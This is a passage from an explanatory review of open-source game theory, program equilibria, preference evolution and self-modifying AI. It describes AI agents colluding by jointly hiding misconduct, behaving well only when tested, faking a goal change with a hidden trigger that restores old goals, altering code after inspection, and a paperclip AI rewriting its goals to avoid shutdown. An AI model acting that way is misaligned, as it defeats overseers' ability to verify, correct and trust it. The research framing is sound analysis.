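Now let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and let B be the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. Peano Arithmetic can prove each of these lines:

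1. □A → B, and □B → A. This is just what the two programs' code specifies: each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). Anyone with a proof of both statements has a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as X.

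Since there is a proof that both programs cooperate, each FairBot finds a proof that the other will, and cooperates.

Critch and colleagues explain the last step, which can feel like a trick, with a sentence Ψ: "If this sentence is provable, the agents will cooperate." Logicians can construct self-referring sentences like this in arithmetic. Suppose Ψ is provable. Then it is also provable that Ψ is provable, because checking a proof is routine. Together, these two facts give a proof that the agents cooperate, which makes FairBots cooperate. So if Ψ is provable, the agents cooperate. That statement is Ψ itself, so this reasoning proves Ψ, and the agents do cooperate.

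Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, so neither player can earn more than 3 by switching programs.

FairBot tolerates self-modification much better than CliqueBot. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they reason from different axioms. An agent could therefore reorganise its code or add new skills and keep its partners' cooperation, as long as they could still prove that it would cooperate with them. This condition is demanding because, as Critch and colleagues note, a program like FairBot defects against an opponent whose code is too tangled to analyse, even if that opponent would have cooperated. An agent that deals with FairBots therefore has a reason to keep its code easy to verify whenever it changes.

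### PrudentBot and the cost of checking

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and gets a payoff of 3 when it could have gotten 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it finds proofs that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot would cooperate with DefectBot.

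The second proof needs a slightly stronger set of axioms. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so to predict this, PrudentBot has to prove that no such proof exists. That requires ruling out a contradiction in Peano Arithmetic, since a contradiction would let it prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. Kurt Gödel proved that Peano Arithmetic can't prove it is free of contradictions unless it contains one. PrudentBot therefore looks for its second proof in Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. With this addition, it cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against CooperateBot, and never gets 0.

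Whether this is an improvement depends on who the unconditional cooperators are. Critch and colleagues suggest that PrudentBots could drive CooperateBots out of a population, which would leave DefectBots with no agents to exploit. But a person who always cooperated with an AI agent would get a payoff of 3 against FairBot and 0 against PrudentBot.

PrudentBot is also useful when analysing an opponent lowers an agent's payoff. Two FairBots are then no longer an equilibrium, because either owner could switch to CooperateBot and still receive cooperation without that loss. If everyone did this, a DefectBot would earn 5 from each of them. A few PrudentBots can prevent this. Suppose that each test lowers the payoff by 0.06, and that FairBot runs one test and PrudentBot runs two. In a population of 95 percent FairBots, 3 percent CooperateBots and 2 percent PrudentBots, all three types average 2.94,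 so no owner gains by switching to another of these types, and a DefectBot would average 1.12.

### Limited reasoning and machine-checked proofs

The original FairBot would have to search through infinitely many proofs, so nobody could run it. Critch's version searches only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues call this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

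Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Roughly, suppose we can prove from the axioms that, for all large k, a statement about k is true if it has a proof of at most k characters. Then the statement is provable for every k above some threshold. It follows that two bounded FairBots cooperate if k is large enough. The result also covers other pairs of programs in which each cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that the other will. If k is too small for any useful proof, FairBot defects against everyone, including copies of itself.

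*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists the required size of k as an open problem. Trying every possible proof may also be too slow, because the time needed grows exponentially with the proof's length. Critch and colleagues reply that the programs can search in any order. If both try the known proof of cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Similarly, an agent that had just modified itself could give its partner a proof that the new version still cooperates, and the partner would only have to check it.

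Agents can also cooperate this way when their behaviour is probabilistic. Critch and colleagues describe a version of FairBot that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. When two of them meet, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90 percent if q is 0.95.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalizes these results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the work a proof system needs to verify its own proofs is proportional to their length. Duclaux and colleagues built a specific system and proved a weaker bound for it, a polynomial of degree 16, which is still enough to show that two bounded FairBots cooperate. The formalization is about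 159,000 lines long and took two months. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it, and Lean verified all the theorems. The proofs show that a threshold for k exists but don't calculate it.

PrudentBot is harder to adapt because its second test may require a proof that another program's search failed, and proving that a statement has no proof of k characters or fewer may itself take more than k characters. Duclaux and colleagues show that a PrudentBot with the same limit on both tests defects against CooperateBot, as it should. Whether it cooperates with FairBot or a copy of itself depends on how long a proof the system needs to show that no proof up to a given length leads to a contradiction, which is an unsolved problem in logic. Both programs cooperate if the proofs PrudentBot needs fit within its limit, and both defect otherwise.

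### Programs that look cooperative and defect

CUPOD, which stands for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects only if it can prove that its opponent will defect, so it never exploits a cooperator. Critch and colleagues proved that for large k two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD looks friendlier than FairBot. Because a proof that they will defect would make them defect, Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists.

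The table compares it with some other designs, assuming that k is large.

| Program | Rule | Against its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot (DUPOC) | Cooperate only with proof that the opponent cooperates | Both cooperate |
| CUPOD | Defect only with proof that the opponent defects | Both defect |
| CIMCIC | Cooperate only with proof that "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates" | Both cooperate |
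| DIMCID | Defect only with proof that "if I cooperate, the opponent defects" | Both defect |

When k is too small for them to find any proofs, two CUPODs cooperate by default. If both get better at reasoning but keep the same rule, they can switch to defecting. With the same improvement, two FairBots switch from defecting to cooperating. Whether an agent cooperates can therefore depend on how capable it is, even if its rule for dealing with partners stays the same.

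Critch and colleagues conjectured that CUPOD would cooperate with FairBot and FairBot would defect, but couldn't prove it. Duclaux and colleagues proved it using symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code produces CUPOD, and in their proof system the same swap turns any valid proof into another of the same length. The two agents must therefore make opposite choices when they play each other. No agent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates, so FairBot must be the one that defects, which gives it a payoff of 5 and CUPOD a payoff of 0.

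Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large k, DIMCID defects against every program, although its rule sounds like a sensible precaution. It defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent defects". In logic, that statement counts as true whenever "I cooperate" is false. A proof that DIMCID defects is therefore also a proof of the condition that makes it defect, and by Löb's theorem it defects whoever the opponent is. Critch and colleagues designed the rule, which takes only a few lines of code, and misjudged what it would do. In the answer to an exercise they marked "easy", they said that it cooperates with CooperateBot. A person who inspects an agent's new code and finds its rules reasonable could easily make the same kind of mistake.

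Openness can also damage existing cooperation. Critch and colleagues warn that institutions may be cooperating mainly because they don't understand each other well enough to predict a defection. Institutions that are about to become more transparent should first replace CUPOD-like policies with FairBot-like ones.

### Cooperation between different designs

Agents that have modified themselves separately are unlikely to end up with the same program. Oesterheld examined whether four robust designs cooperate with one another: FairBot, PrudentBot, CIMCIC and a program that uses simulation. The simulating program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs its opponent's program and copies how the opponent would treat it. Because every simulation has some chance of stopping, two such programs don't run each other forever. If ε is 0.1, an opponent that always defects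 expects a payoff of 1.4, while one that cooperates gets 3.

Every pairing of the four cooperates and forms a program equilibrium, provided that ε is small and PrudentBot's second test allows for some unconditional cooperation. An agent could therefore switch between these robust designs without losing its partners. CliqueBot cooperates with none of the four. However, Oesterheld assumes unlimited proof searches, and for bounded programs, PrudentBot's cooperation with FairBot, CIMCIC and itself still depends on the unsolved problem about consistency proofs.

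Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight programs in which those with above-average payoffs became more common. When they assumed that the disputed proofs don't fit within the limit, every population ended up fully cooperative, although mutual defection remained an equilibrium. Under the opposite assumption, about 96 percent did. FairBot mattered most, since no program in the set could do better against a population of FairBots than FairBot did.

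### Partial information and similarity scores

Few real agents would let others read all of their code. Duclaux and colleagues describe games, studied by Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in which each program sees only a score for how similar it is to its opponent. The idea resembles an older argument for cooperation by Howard, quoted by Barasz and colleagues: two good students given the same arithmetic problem will get the same answer, so two players who are alike enough will make the same choice, and both do better if that choice is to cooperate.

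Whether this works depends on what the score measures. Suppose a program cooperates with anything at least 95 percent similar to itself, and the score compares text. An agent can copy the program, edit one line so that it defects, and still score 99 percent. The edited copy gets 5 by defecting against the original, so two copies of the original aren't an equilibrium. But a harmless upgrade that rewrites a tenth of the code ends cooperation. The score can sustain cooperation only if it falls below the threshold whenever an agent changes its code to defect.

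Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, program equilibria can produce only the equilibria of the original game (leaving aside equilibria in which players choose their programs at random). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing has the same problem, because an agent that can recognise a test can behave well in it and differently everywhere else.

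They also used their eight programs to measure how much information cooperation needs. Transparency ranged from 0, where a program learned nothing about its opponent, to 1, where it learned exactly which program it faced. Each program cooperated if it was sufficiently confident that its opponent was one it would normally cooperate with. When programs required 80 percent confidence and received a signal based on the opponent's behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. With a 50 percent requirement, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 for a signal based on the code's text. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The low threshold for text gives limited reassurance, because players had to choose from the eight programs and couldn't submit a near-copy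 edited to defect.

A small loss of transparency can therefore end cooperation all at once. But Duclaux and colleagues are mainly worried about cooperation that people don't want. If two AI systems are supposed to report each other's misconduct, they may cooperate by both staying silent. Levine warns that mutually transparent agents could collude against the people they work for in ways those people can't detect.

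People can't take part in these arrangements in the same way because they have no source code to show, but organisations can come closer. Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions that inspect each other's policies and staff. Each has adopted a rule that it cooperates once it knows the other will. The institutions then sign a joint statement predicting that both will cooperate. Given their rules, this prediction is self-fulfilling, even though it isn't a contract and nobody enforces it.

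### Code that changes after a partner has read it

Program equilibrium assumes that the program a partner reads is the one that acts. Suppose an agent shows its partner FairBot's code, and the partner, which also runs FairBot, proves that the agent will cooperate and so cooperates itself. If the agent replaces FairBot with DefectBot before acting, it gets 5 and the partner gets 0, even though the partner's proof about FairBot was correct.

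A partner who knows that the agent can change its code after it has been read learns nothing useful from reading it. The theorem about undetectable changes covers programs that look alike when players submit them, but the same reasoning applies here, because a later change can't affect what the partner saw. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides therefore defect, as they would if they couldn't read each other's code.

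For a one-off deal, the parties could run both programs on a computer that neither can alter until both have acted. In a longer relationship, the partner would have to reread the agent's code after every change, or get an assurance that covers the agent's successors.

A proof can cover some self-modification. If a program rewrites itself by a fixed procedure, a proof that it will cooperate in round 50 takes into account all the rewriting it does before then. But the agents in use today change in response to tasks and feedback that nobody knows in advance. A partner would need to prove that the agent's update rule f produces a cooperative version for any tasks and feedback. If the agent can also rewrite f, the proof has to cover every rule it might adopt. Even then, the proof guarantees cooperation only if the agent's owner cannot replace the program from outside. Löb's theorem is also an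 obstacle rather than a help when an agent tries to prove such things about its own successors.

Proofs of this kind are far out of reach for a large neural network. Duclaux and colleagues call their own programs toys by comparison. They hope that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside such networks, will eventually help agents reason about one another.

### Language models that write and read strategies

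Language models can already write ordinary programs to act for them, and these programs are much easier to inspect than the models themselves. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies how well models understand such programs and what the models do when they can rewrite their programs repeatedly.

The first experiment used 239 strategies for the iterated (repeated) Prisoner's Dilemma from a public Python library. A model read each strategy's code and predicted whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the code to find the right answer. To make sure the models weren't relying on names and comments, the researchers also prepared a "masked" version without comments or informative class names, and an "obfuscated" version in which every name was a meaningless string.

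Of the twelve models tested, OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88 percent correct on masked code and 84 percent on obfuscated code. Several others did nearly as well when told to reason step by step. This instruction raised Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code from 40 to 80 percent. Strategies that involved chance were harder to predict.

These results suggest that models can follow a program's logic without helpful labels. But even the best model was wrong about roughly one program in eight, whereas a FairBot that finds a proof is never wrong. The test was also easier than the problem a real partner faces. A program that always cooperates and one that retaliates after any defection both cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator, so they count as the same in the test, although only the first is easy to exploit.

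In the second experiment, two agents based on the open-weight model Kimi-K2 played each other over ten "meta-rounds". In each meta-round, each agent wrote a Python program, and the two programs then played ten rounds of a game, during which they could read each other's code. Before writing its next program, an agent could study its opponent's previous one and the results so far. The researchers ran every pairing ten times.

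The two games were the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the usual payoffs, and the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. A player scores 1 for a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one of those coins. A player cooperates by taking only coins of its own colour and defects by taking any coin.

Each agent had one of three instructions. Payoff maximisers tried to score as much as possible. Cooperative agents tried to do the same without deceiving or exploiting the opponent. Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent wherever it helped, including through how their code looked.

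All three types generally scored highest against cooperative agents. The other two types exploited the cooperative agents but caused only moderate losses, and deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. Another language model, GPT-4o, classified the tactics in each program. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponent's previous program. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency. In one Coin Game, a deceptive agent wrote a program that simulated the opponent's reply to each of its possible moves and picked the move with the best result.

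The programs read their opponent's code most in the first meta-round and much less after that. The agents were still reacting to each other, since GPT-4o classified only 9.9 percent of later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. But they adapted mostly between meta-rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their code became simpler as they settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. In the Coin Game, their code mostly became more complex.

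The cooperation in these games therefore probably comes more from repetition than from program equilibrium. Tit-for-tat depends only on the opponent's past moves, so an agent can play it without reading the opponent's code. An agent that has studied its opponent's last program also can't be sure what the next one will do.

Finally, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked which types would survive in a large population. They used the average payoffs from the games and a standard evolutionary model, replicator dynamics, in which

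rate of change of a type's share = its share × (its average payoff − the population's average payoff)

In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative agents did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit-for-tat is easy to write, while a good Coin Game strategy has to deal with space and timing.

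Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the results as approximate program equilibria. The evolutionary model compares only three sets of instructions, so some other program might do better against the survivors. They also acknowledge that they studied only two games with two players each, that real agents would rarely see all of each other's code, and that the language models may have learned well-known strategies from their training data. They didn't use formal proofs and left open whether code written by language models could pass machine-checked tests of safety.

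The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are much better programmers, so 88 percent is probably a poor guide to what models can do now. Later research has addressed parts of the problem. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), models wrote 9,216 strategies for social dilemmas, under instructions to favour either the group or themselves, but those programs responded to the history of the game and didn't read one another's code. The Lean proofs by Duclaux and colleagues show that newer models can produce verified predictions of how programs will treat each other, but those programs were short and people had designed them for the purpose. An agent that wanted to reassure its partners this way would need such proofs for code it had written itself, and new ones each time it changed that code.

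## Changing one's own preferences to win cooperation

An AI agent that keeps its code private could still let partners see its preferences. If it dislikes cheating, it has a reason to cooperate even when nobody could punish a defection, and a partner who knows this can safely cooperate in return. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, gives the example of blushing. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as a blusher can be a great advantage in situations that call for trust. People mostly can't choose whether they blush, but a self-modifying agent might be able to give itself an equivalent trait. Whether that would benefit the agent depends largely on what its partners can observe.

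### How preferences spread

Economists have mostly studied this as a question about evolution. In the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992, individuals act on their own preferences, but objective payoffs determine which preferences spread. For example, someone who feels guilty about cheating may choose mutual cooperation, with an objective payoff of 3, over exploiting a partner for 5. The payoff of 3 then determines how common such guilt becomes in the next generation, through inheritance or imitation. Alger and Weibull (2018) explain in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* that researchers usually assume behaviour adapts quickly and preferences slowly.

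In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) allow individuals to have any preferences over the outcomes of a two-person game. The observability p is the chance that agents who meet can see each other's true preferences. Roughly, an outcome is stable if a small group of newcomers with different preferences can't do better than the existing population or greatly change how it behaves.

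If players can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would earn more if everyone used it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual cooperation is efficient. If players can't observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the objective game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. All strict equilibria are stable in this case, and mutual defection is strict because a player who switched alone would earn less.

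When preferences are hidden, nobody can reward a partner for having good ones, so a newcomer who maximises its objective payoff will do better than a population that isn't at an equilibrium. If preferences are visible, newcomers can recognise one another and cooperate among themselves, while treating everyone else as the existing population does. Game theorists call this a "secret handshake".

For outcomes that don't involve randomising, Dekel and colleagues found that these conclusions still hold when p is slightly below 1 or slightly above 0, except that an inefficient strict equilibrium such as mutual defection can become unstable at any p above 0.

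### A handshake in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose everyone in a large population defects, and a few newcomers arrive who value mutual cooperation at 6 instead of 3. A newcomer still prefers to defect against a defector, but prefers to cooperate with a partner who will cooperate. When two agents meet, both see each other's preferences with probability p, and otherwise neither does. Newcomers cooperate only when they see that the partner shares their preferences. If they see nothing, they defect, because the partner is almost certainly an incumbent.

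When two newcomers meet, each gets an objective payoff of 3 with probability p and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2p. Incumbents always get 1, and so do newcomers who meet them. So newcomers do slightly better on average whenever p is above zero. If they are 1 percent of the population and p is 0.1, their average is 1.002, which is enough for them to spread.

Cooperation might still not be secure once nearly everyone shared the newcomers' preferences. These agents would have reason to cooperate even with partners they couldn't read, and would average 3. But a selfish agent entering then would get 5 from partners who failed to read it and 1 from the rest. If each partner reads it with probability p, it would average 5 − 4p, which is more than 3 whenever p is below one half.

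Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, analyse a similar example in which each player independently either sees or fails to see the other's preferences. An agent that recognises a partner then can't be sure that the partner has recognised it. With p at 0.1, the newcomers described earlier would have to value mutual cooperation at 14 or more to take the risk. Tu and Juang's newcomers are indifferent between all outcomes, so they are willing to cooperate anyway, and mutual defection again fails at every p above zero. But when preferences are almost unobservable, no fixed combination of choices is stable in their game.

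They also study players from separate populations with fixed roles, such as buyers and sellers, which is closer to the relation between people and AI agents. With perfect observability, a stable outcome must be Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. With p even slightly below 1, stability guarantees only that no alternative would make everyone strictly better off. In one of their games, an outcome that gives each side a payoff of 5 is stable at every p below 1, even though another outcome would give one side 5 and the other 10. The side that would stay at 5 gains nothing from the change and would do worse whenever the two sides failed to coordinate. If a better arrangement benefited only people, this kind of selection among AI agents might never produce it.

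### Mistakes and imitators

The handshake works at low p because newcomers who see a partner's preferences always see them correctly. Pardo (2015), in *A Note on The Evolution of Preferences*, attributes the surprising result of Dekel and colleagues to this assumption. In the published version, *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (2017), Pardo proves that all strict equilibria are stable if signals about preferences are almost uninformative, however often agents receive those signals.

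Even a low error rate can erase the newcomers' advantage. Suppose they are 1 percent of the population and always recognise each other, but mistake one incumbent in fifty for one of their own. For each real partner they find, they also cooperate with about two incumbents. They gain 2 from the partner and lose 1 to each incumbent, which leaves them with no advantage. A smaller group would lose its advantage at an even lower error rate. Perfect recognition in one meeting out of ten can therefore support cooperation in cases where imperfect recognition in every meeting cannot.

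Imitators are a more serious problem, because they cause such mistakes on purpose. Suppose some agents show every outward sign of the newcomers' preferences but always defect. With probability p, a genuine cooperator sees the signs and cooperates, and the imitator gets 5. The table shows the average payoff to the agent in each row.

| | Meets a defector | Meets a genuine cooperator | Meets an imitator |
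|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Genuine cooperator | 1 | 1 + 2p | 1 − p |
| Imitator | 1 | 1 + 4p | 1 |

Imitators do better than genuine cooperators at any ratio of the two. Once there are more than twice as many imitators as genuine cooperators, the genuine ones do worse than plain defectors and begin to disappear. Raising p only speeds this up, because p here measures how often partners see the signs. To sustain cooperation, partners have to observe the preference itself, or something an agent can't have without it. A label such as "cooperative" or a friendly manner isn't enough if a defector can copy it.

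Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, let the ability to deceive evolve alongside preferences. In their model, greater cognitive sophistication is costly but gives an agent some chance of deceiving a less sophisticated partner about both its preferences and what it is about to do. When deception fails, both see each other's preferences. For most games in which players can punish one another, Heller and Mohlin show that an efficient outcome is stable if and only if

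gain from deviating < cost of extra sophistication / probability that it deceives

where the right side takes whichever level of sophistication makes the ratio smallest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the gain from deviating is 2. If extra sophistication costs 0.5 and deceives one partner in five, the ratio is 2.5 and cooperation is stable. If it deceives half of them, the ratio falls to 1 and cooperation is no longer stable. An agent that improved its ability to mislead people could cross this line without changing its goals at all. In a stag hunt there is no such line, because a hunter gains nothing by deserting a partner who is hunting stag.

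More recent work also relies on preferences being observable. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) finds that altruistic preferences can evolve and bring about cooperation in every class of two-strategy game, but it assumes that agents know exactly how altruistic their opponents are. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), which applies the indirect evolutionary approach to AI, moral AI has value as a commitment because it is observable.

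Alger and Weibull describe how unselfish preferences can survive even when other agents can't see them. If agents with rare preferences meet each other more often than they would by chance, selection favours a partly moral concern for what would happen if others acted the same way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a few unconditional cooperators would do better than a population of defectors if more than a third of their encounters were with each other. Copies of one AI system that mostly dealt with each other could satisfy this condition, but their cooperation might not extend to anyone else.

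### An AI that rewrites its own goals

A self-modifying agent could change its preferences without waiting for evolution. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an advanced AI might deliberately change its utility function, a numerical description of what it wants, so that others would trust it. An agent normally has reason to preserve its goals, because it judges any proposed change by its current goals. But if a change would make others treat it much better, the agent may achieve more of its original goal by pursuing other goals too.

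The main example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips and expects its programmers to switch it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they would realise it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and what the programmers want. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off.

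Suppose a human and an AI play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the human chooses first and the AI then replies. If the human cooperates, the AI can get 5 by defecting or 3 by cooperating, so the human expects betrayal and defects, and both get 1. If the AI gives itself a penalty of 3 for betraying a cooperator before the human chooses, defecting would be worth only 2 to it, so it would cooperate. If the human can see this change, both cooperate and get 3, which is 2 more for the AI even by its old utility function.

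Miller and colleagues give three conditions that are likely to hold in most cases where an agent changes its own utility function to win cooperation. The agent must expect the change to serve its old utility function, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its utility function at least in part. An AI that quickly became more powerful than everyone else would not care how others treated it and would probably keep its original goals, so this incentive would protect people least from the AIs they have most reason to fear.

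The ability to change goals can also weaken other reasons to trust an agent. A bad reputation harms an agent less if it can break a promise, then visibly make itself honest and find new partners. Once everyone knows that an agent could make itself honest, its failure to do so becomes evidence against it.

An agent can also commit to a particular action, whatever its partner wants, without changing its preferences. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton point out that models of preference evolution usually exclude such agents. When the models include them, concern for others is no longer the only stable result. In a single game, a fixed action is simpler and can win. If agents play many different games and each special rule carries a large enough complexity penalty, a general concern for others becomes stable again. This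 gives some reason to expect an AI that deals with many kinds of partners to adopt broad preferences instead of many separate commitments.

### Faking the change

Judged by its original utility function, the paperclip AI would do even better if it only pretended to change, because such an imitator could collect 5 where an AI that had really changed would get 3. Miller and colleagues expect partners to realise this and demand evidence that is hard to fake. An AI that wanted their trust would therefore have reason to choose goals that are easy to verify and to rewrite its code so that others could read it. Agents that didn't want to reveal everything might submit to a program that examined their code and reported only their utility functions. For today's neural networks, such verification depends on practical methods of inspecting an AI's motives.

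Some fake preference changes would pass even a perfect inspection. For example, an AI could hide something like a computer virus that would later restore its old utility function, then adopt a new one. The new version wouldn't know about the virus and, if asked, would truthfully say that it meant to keep its word. It would also have a reason to search for such traps, because it would no longer want its old goals back. Partners could help it search, but the risk of reversion would still make the change less valuable to everyone, including the AI considering it.

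### Preferences that strengthen a bargaining position

Preferences can win an agent trust or concessions, and in both cases they work because partners see them and respond. Miller and colleagues describe two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one has visibly made itself hate any share below $80, the other's best reply is to accept $20. If both have done this, neither gets anything.

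Suppose both agents choose their preferences at the same time, and two ordinary agents would split the money equally. Against an ordinary partner, a tough agent gets $80 instead of $50, so it isn't an equilibrium for both to stay ordinary. If neither can tell what the other will choose, the equilibrium is for each to become tough with probability 0.6. They then fail to agree 36 percent of the time, and each gets $32 on average. A person who can't rewrite their own preferences is in a worse position, since the agent can become tough and leave them with $20.

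Visible preferences can also become spiteful. DiGiovanni and colleagues discuss a game in which two players choose levels of activity a and b, and the first gets a(m + κb − a), where m is a positive constant and κ measures how much one player's activity helps or harms the other. If players can differ only in the weight they give to each other's payoff, the stable weight is κ/(2 − κ). When m is 1 and κ is 0.5, each player gives the other's payoff a weight of one third, and both get about 0.47 instead of the 0.44 that selfish players would get. When κ is −1, the weight is *minus* one third, so each player is willing to accept a lower payoff to hurt the other. A player would gain by being the only spiteful one, because the other would reduce its activity, but when both are spiteful, each gets about 0.09 instead of 0.11.

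Dekel and colleagues' result implies that, if any preferences are possible, newcomers who recognize each other by a secret handshake could invade such a spiteful population. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that the handshake requires a more complicated strategy than always taking the same action, so an inefficient outcome may survive if complexity lowers fitness enough.

Partners could remove the incentive to bargain this way by ignoring any preference an agent adopted to get better terms. But they would need to know what the agent wanted before the change, and to tell a bargaining move from an ordinary change of goals.

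### Where the comparison with evolution fails

Evolution selects preferences by their objective payoffs, whereas a self-modifying agent judges a new preference by the goals it already has. It might refuse a change that would raise its payoff, or accept one that would lower it, if doing so served those goals. The evolutionary results therefore can't predict which preferences a particular agent will choose, but they are more informative about which agents would become common if users and developers kept the ones with the highest payoffs.

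Intense competition could bring the two processes closer together. Miller and colleagues imagine many AIs with the same technology competing for scarce resources, where even a slight disadvantage is fatal. If agents prefer allies who care more about their allies, each AI must devote more of its utility function to being a good ally than its rivals do. Unless the AIs agree to limit this, the survivors give up nearly all of their original goals. This process could make AIs cooperative whatever goals they started with, but they would be competing for the trust of agents that could help them survive, and those agents might not include people.

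In the evolutionary models, an individual also keeps its preferences throughout a meeting, whereas a self-modifying agent could change its goals or code after a partner has inspected them. Evolution produces imitators by chance, but an agent can study a partner's test and design itself to pass. The formal results concern rare newcomers in a very large population, while a developer can change every copy of a widely used system in one update.

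Finally, an agent that can choose its goals can change them again, and a series of changes can leave it with goals that the original agent would have hated. In an example by Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance by both giving half weight to each product. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. Under their new utility function, the extra thumbtacks from peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although it approved each step. It could have prevented this if, at the first change, it had also made itself averse to any later change that its original utility function would reject. This precaution could reassure the thumbtack maximiser only if it also protected the weight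 on thumbtacks, since an ally has little reason to trust a new preference that the next modification could easily erase.

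## Keeping cooperative behaviour through self-modification

An agent that has made itself cooperative could undo the change in a later modification, so its partners need a reason to expect that it won't want to. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents would choose to keep their properties. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to remove them from itself or its successors, so that they repeat over time like tiles across a floor.

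Here, an agent means a series of moments, each of which makes one decision. One moment trusts another if it would not prefer to modify that moment, given the opportunity. A single property rarely tiles (persists through self-modification) by itself. For example, whether an agent stays honest depends on whether its goals, its way of making decisions and its expectations of what honesty will achieve also last.

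Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied tiling in a 2013 draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They added a requirement called the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, that an agent must be able to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict. If the agent could predict everything the successor would do, the successor would hardly be more capable than the agent. A chess player can be confident that a strong program will win without knowing its moves, and trust in a successor has to rest on similarly general knowledge of how it decides.

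### Agents that act only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered agents that take an action only after proving that it is safe. Suppose such an agent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms, T. Before it can approve the successor, it has to prove, for every action b that the successor might take:

if the successor takes b, then b is safe.

By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove something close to this:

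if the successor takes b, then T contains a proof that b is safe.

To close the gap, the agent needs to know that if T contains a proof that b is safe, then b is safe. Löb's theorem, which also makes two FairBots cooperate, implies that T can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe. The agent would therefore have to do all the successor's reasoning in advance, which the Vingean principle rules out. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, also stops an agent from relying on its own future decisions, even if it never modifies itself.

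Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that delegation is demanding because the agent has to vouch in advance for every judgement its successor might make. The problem is much easier if the successor only thinks and the original agent still does the acting, but then the original has to stay in charge.

An agent can trust a successor that has weaker axioms. Let T be a set of axioms, and let T+1 be T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. An agent that uses T+1 can approve a successor that uses T, but that successor can prove less and can approve only a successor with even weaker axioms. If the first agent starts with a hundred such assumptions, they run out after a hundred successors. Starting with infinitely many doesn't help, because every descending sequence of these systems ends after a finite number of steps.

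Another idea is to relax the rule so that an action counts as acceptable if it is safe or can be proved acceptable. But Löb's theorem then implies that every action is acceptable, however dangerous.

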